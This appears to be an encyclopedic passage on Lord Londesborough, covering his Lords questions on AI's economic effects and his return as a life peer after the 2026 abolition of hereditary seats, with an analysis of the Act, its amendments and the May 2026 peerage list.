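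Even so, he argued that the UK was "in dire need of AI". With an ageing population, a shrinking workforce and record numbers of long-term sick, he said, it could not keep growing by adding low-skilled jobs or lengthening hours. He was cautious about how much AI would help. Smartphones, online shopping and video calls had transformed daily life, yet innovation and better working practices had added only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth before the pandemic. He feared that AI, like the digital economy before it, might leave a few giant companies with most of the market and increase wealth inequality.

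Many speakers that day wanted new rules for AI. Londesborough instead asked how the government would encourage many AI companies in the UK rather than a dominant few, and how it would help small firms invest in AI after cutting research tax credits. Viscount Camrose, the minister, answered neither question directly, but mentioned public funding for AI research and meetings with British start-ups. Replying to other peers, he said that AI could create more jobs than it destroyed, and cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 50 per cent of organisations expected AI to create job growth and 25 per cent expected losses. The survey counted organisations, not jobs, so it cannot show whether the gains would be larger than the losses.

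Londesborough's next recorded question on AI, on 1 September 2025, followed a trial of AI tools in the civil service. He called the results encouraging and asked for training across the public sector, and for members of the Lords in particular. Lord Vallance, the science minister, agreed. He cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report that found 95 per cent of companies got very little benefit from AI, and said training was one of the things that distinguished the rest.

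By April 2026 peers were debating whether AI was already putting people out of work. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, summarised the government's first assessment, published that January. Hiring had fallen faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but it was unclear whether AI was the cause. Londesborough suggested that AI was becoming "a rather convenient punchbag" for rising unemployment. He blamed low growth, poor productivity and higher taxes and costs on jobs, and urged ministers to encourage new roles in technology, data and financial services.

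Lloyd did not address his point about taxes. She said that the AI sector already employed 86,000 people, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected widespread use of AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even the top of that range, added to the 0.6 per cent a year that the UK managed before the pandemic, would give 1.9 per cent, just short of the 2 per cent he had wanted.

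His explanation of unemployment is plausible but incomplete. Higher National Insurance and a higher minimum wage should reduce hiring most in low-paid and part-time work, such as hospitality and retail. They do not readily explain why hiring fell faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, although a general slowdown might have affected those occupations more for other reasons. The January assessment therefore supports his view that AI has not been proved responsible, but it gives no grounds for ruling AI out. It also does not test his 2023 forecast, which runs to 2033 and concerned how many workers AI might replace, not how many would become unemployed. According to Westminster Brief's *Employment* (2026), ministers were still citing the assessment in July 2026 and promising to train 10 million people in AI skills.

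The April question was his only recorded contribution on AI in the first seven months of 2026. In the four weeks after returning to the chamber that June, he asked about stamp duty, skills in the building trade, public contracts and hiring.

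## The end of hereditary seats and his return as a life peer

Parliament abolished the hereditary seat Lord Londesborough had won in 2021, so he asked his questions in June and July 2026 as a life peer. Labour had promised the change in its manifesto, and two months after the party took office, in September 2024, Keir Starmer's ministers brought in the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill. It received royal assent on 18 March 2026, and the last hereditary members lost their seats when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April.

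### What the Act removed and what it left

The main provision of UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026) deletes the section of the 1999 Act that exempted up to 92 hereditary peers from exclusion, so nobody can now sit by right of an inherited title. The Act also cancels any writ of summons that a hereditary peer had received for the current Parliament. Without that clause, a departing member might have argued that an existing writ remained valid for the next session.

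The Act does not abolish any titles. Londesborough was still the 9th Baron on 30 April, and his heir can still inherit the barony. The House of Lords no longer has any say over disputed claims to hereditary titles. Those claims mattered more to the House when a title could bring a seat. The Act also repeals the rule that had kept excepted hereditary peers out of the House of Commons.

The Earl Marshal and the Lord Great Chamberlain also lost their seats, though they keep their ceremonial duties. In a July 2025 speech recorded in Hansard, one peer called their removal "very mean-spirited", arguing that they do a different job from other hereditary peers and do it better as members of the House.

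### The arguments over inherited seats

The government argued that nobody should vote on legislation solely because of their inheritance, however hard they worked. Voters can remove an MP, and a life peer has at least been judged on something they did, but a hereditary peer could stand in a by-election only because of an ancestor's title. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the Lords, opened the second reading in December 2024 and said that Parliament had accepted this principle in 1999 but had made an exception to it (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024).

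Ministers also compared the Lords with legislatures abroad. The UK government's *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords* described Lesotho's Senate as the only other legislative body with a hereditary element. This is an overstatement, because Tonga's nobles choose nine members of its assembly from among themselves and Zimbabwe's Senate includes traditional chiefs. However, the objection in principle to hereditary seats does not depend on the comparison.

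Lord True, who led the Conservative opposition in the Lords, accepted an end to the by-elections that brought in new hereditary peers but objected to dismissing the ones already there. In Hansard's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill Debate*, he regretted that members who seldom took part would be whipped to vote out others who did. If Parliament only stopped the by-elections, deaths and retirements would gradually empty the hereditary seats, and the House would keep its experienced members in the meantime. Crossbenchers made a similar case about experience. Their hereditary members included two deputy speakers, Viscount Colville of Culross and Lord Russell of Liverpool, and Lord Vaux of Harrowden, a former chairman of the House's Finance Committee.

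The Lords voted for this gentler version by 280 to 243 on 2 July 2025. UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025) shows that 249 of the 280 votes came from Conservatives and two from bishops, so at most 29 came from crossbenchers.

A week later the House voted by 265 to 247 for an amendment from Lord True to allow life peerages that carried no seat. According to UK Parliament, this was also a government defeat. The amendment would have let a prime minister honour someone without adding to the size of the House.

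The Commons rejected both changes on 4 September. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister, complained in Hansard's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025) that MPs had sent the Lords a Bill with one simple aim. MPs voted by 336 to 77 against letting the sitting hereditary members stay. The government's best reply to Lord True was that hereditary members could have remained for decades under his party's plan. The youngest of them, Lord Harlech, was 39 in March 2026 and might have sat into the 2060s.

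Some peers worried instead that patronage would replace inheritance. An excepted hereditary peer owed the seat to birth and a by-election, and did not need a party leader's favour to get or keep it. The Earl of Caithness, a Conservative hereditary peer, proposed writing into the Bill that it created a chamber "wholly nominated by the Prime Minister". His wording, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Committee of the Whole House* (2025), is an overstatement, because Church of England bishops hold 26 seats and the House of Lords Appointments Commission, an independent body, recommends some crossbenchers. But the prime minister decides how many peerages to create and when.

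On 2 July 2025 the Lords rejected two amendments that could have limited patronage. The first, which would have stopped the creation of life peerages against the Appointments Commission's advice, failed by 55 votes to 234. UK Parliament lists only two Conservatives in favour, neither of them Caithness. Most Conservatives seem to have objected less to patronage than to losing their hereditary colleagues. Caithness did support the second amendment, which would have required the government to propose a democratic mandate for the House and lost by 84 to 263, according to UK Parliament. His position was at least consistent, since elections would remove both inheritance and patronage.

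The Electoral Reform Society's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill (2024)* (2024) welcomed the Bill as an important step but said that much more needed to be done. The political economist Huw Macartney argues in *Lords on Boards* (2026) that a new economic elite has replaced the old aristocracy. His team found that more than 250 members of the Lords held over 800 paid private directorships between them. This is a good reason not to treat appointment as proof of merit, but it does not justify inherited seats. Londesborough already had directorships and shareholdings as a hereditary member, so in his case the route into the House made no difference to whether he had business interests.

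Searches found no speech by Londesborough on the Bill. Parliament publishes how each member voted, but his votes on the Bill remain unconfirmed. It is therefore unclear whether he wanted the hereditary members to stay.

### The agreement of 10 March 2026

The Bill returned to the Lords six months after the Commons had rejected the changes. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Smith told the House that the government had reached an understanding with the opposition. She accepted that the Conservatives "rely significantly on the experience of hereditary peers", on the front bench and in committees, and said that crossbenchers had made a similar case. The government would therefore give each group an agreed number of life peerages. The Conservatives dropped their resistance, and the Lords did not insist on their amendments.

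She did not state the number or promise a place to any individual. Press reports that day put the Conservative share at 15, and 15 Conservatives appeared on the list two months later. She said the Conservatives could nominate people from inside or outside the House, subject to the Appointments Commission's propriety checks.

Three hereditary members had already received life peerages in a December 2025 list. The UK government's *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026), published on 12 May, added 26 more, including Londesborough. The table compares both rounds with the membership the House of Lords Library recorded on 10 March.

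| Group | Hereditary members, 10 March 2026 | Life peerages, December 2025 | Life peerages, May 2026 | Share receiving one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44 | 0 | 15 | 34% |
| Crossbench | 31 | 1 | 9 | 32% |
| Labour | 4 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Liberal Democrat | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Non-affiliated | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 85 | 3 | 26 | 34% |

About a third of the hereditary members, 29 of 85, kept or regained a place as life peers. The government ended the inherited right to sit, as it had promised, but the agreement did little to make the House more diverse, because all the hereditary members were men.

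Experience, measured in years in the House, does not explain which crossbenchers were chosen. According to the Library's figures, the ten who received life peerages had served for an average of about 14 years as hereditary members, compared with about 26 for the 21 who did not. Lord Hampton received one after three and a half years, while Earl Peel did not after almost 53. Age may have counted against the longest-serving members, since Labour had also promised a retirement age of 80, and some members may not have wanted to return.

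Recent activity is a better explanation. The UK government published citations for the new peers on 19 May, and eight of the nine for crossbenchers mention select committee work. Londesborough's mentions the Economic Affairs Committee and adds international affairs, health, media and sport to his better-known subjects. But the government wrote these citations to justify its decisions, and they do not explain why it passed over other active members.

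The selection was less open for crossbenchers than for party peers. The May list names the Labour and Conservative leaders as the nominators of their own peers but gives no nominator for the nine crossbenchers. This lends some weight to the complaint about patronage, because outsiders cannot tell who chose Londesborough over the crossbenchers who lost their seats for good. But he had campaigned against the National Insurance rise, so loyalty to ministers was evidently not a condition.

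### Seven weeks out of the House

Londesborough's membership ended with the session on 29 April. He was not on the December list, and the government had not yet named anyone for the next list, so he left without a public guarantee that he would return.

On 14 April the Senior Deputy Speaker presented a proposal to give departing hereditary members the same access rights as retired members, according to Hansard's *House of Lords Commission* (2026). Eight days later the House agreed that those who returned would not need the full ceremony of introduction, in which a new peer wears robes, walks in with two supporters and hears the letters patent (the monarch's formal document creating the peerage) read aloud. They would only have to take the oath and sign an undertaking to follow the Code of Conduct. Baroness Smith said in Hansard (2026) that this copied the arrangement made in 1999.

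The new session opened on 13 May, the day after the list came out, but Londesborough could not take part until he had received his peerage and sworn the oath. The King created the 26 peerages from 1 to 17 June, two each working day, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. Published lists of peerages date Londesborough's to the afternoon of 16 June.

Searches did not find the notice of his peerage in The London Gazette, the official journal that announces new peerages. Its notice for Lord Grantchester and Lord Reay, who received their peerages on 15 June, fits the published sequence, which puts his on 16 June. That date is therefore very likely right, though his own notice would settle it.

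The date of his oath is less certain. Hansard's *Oaths and Affirmations* (2026) records that members were sworn in on 16 June but gives no names. Two other returning peers, Lord Altrincham and the Earl of Effingham, took the oath on the day of their letters patent, according to the House's minutes for 2 June, which are included in Brooke's *Hereditary Peers given Life Peerages, 2026* (2026), an online discussion of peerage news. If Londesborough did the same, he was out of the House for 48 days and missed just under five weeks of the new session. He must have taken the oath by 7 July, when he asked about public contracts.

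### Length of service

According to the dates on Parliament's record, Londesborough served three years and seven months as a hereditary member in the 1990s, and four years and ten months from June 2021 to April 2026. The two periods add up to the Library's total of eight years and five months.

Of the 85 hereditary members in March 2026, the Library marks 17 as having served before the 1999 reform and later returned through a by-election. Londesborough had the shortest service of the 17. Four of the 17 were on the May list: Londesborough, Lord Cromwell, Lord Grantchester and Lord Russell of Liverpool. The other three on that list had each served at least 26 years.

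### His title and present status

His new title is Baron Londesborough of Richmond Hill, but the House still calls him Lord Londesborough. Under its standing orders, members use their highest title. Both of his are baronies, and the one from 1850 ranks above the one from 2026 because it is older. Lord Vaux of Harrowden also keeps his old name in the House, although his life title is Lord Gilbey. Division lists follow the same practice. In a vote of 21 July 2026, UK Parliament listed Lord Altrincham under his inherited title but described him as a life peer.

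Londesborough therefore sits in the Lords through his new life barony, though he is still known there by his older hereditary title. The life barony will end when he dies. His heir can inherit the 1850 barony but will need an appointment to sit in the Lords.

Londesborough may not keep his seat for life. Labour proposed in its manifesto that members retire at the end of the Parliament in which they turn 80, and when the Bill passed the government said that changes on retirement and participation would follow. He turned 67 in July 2026, so under the manifesto proposal he could stay until at least 2039.
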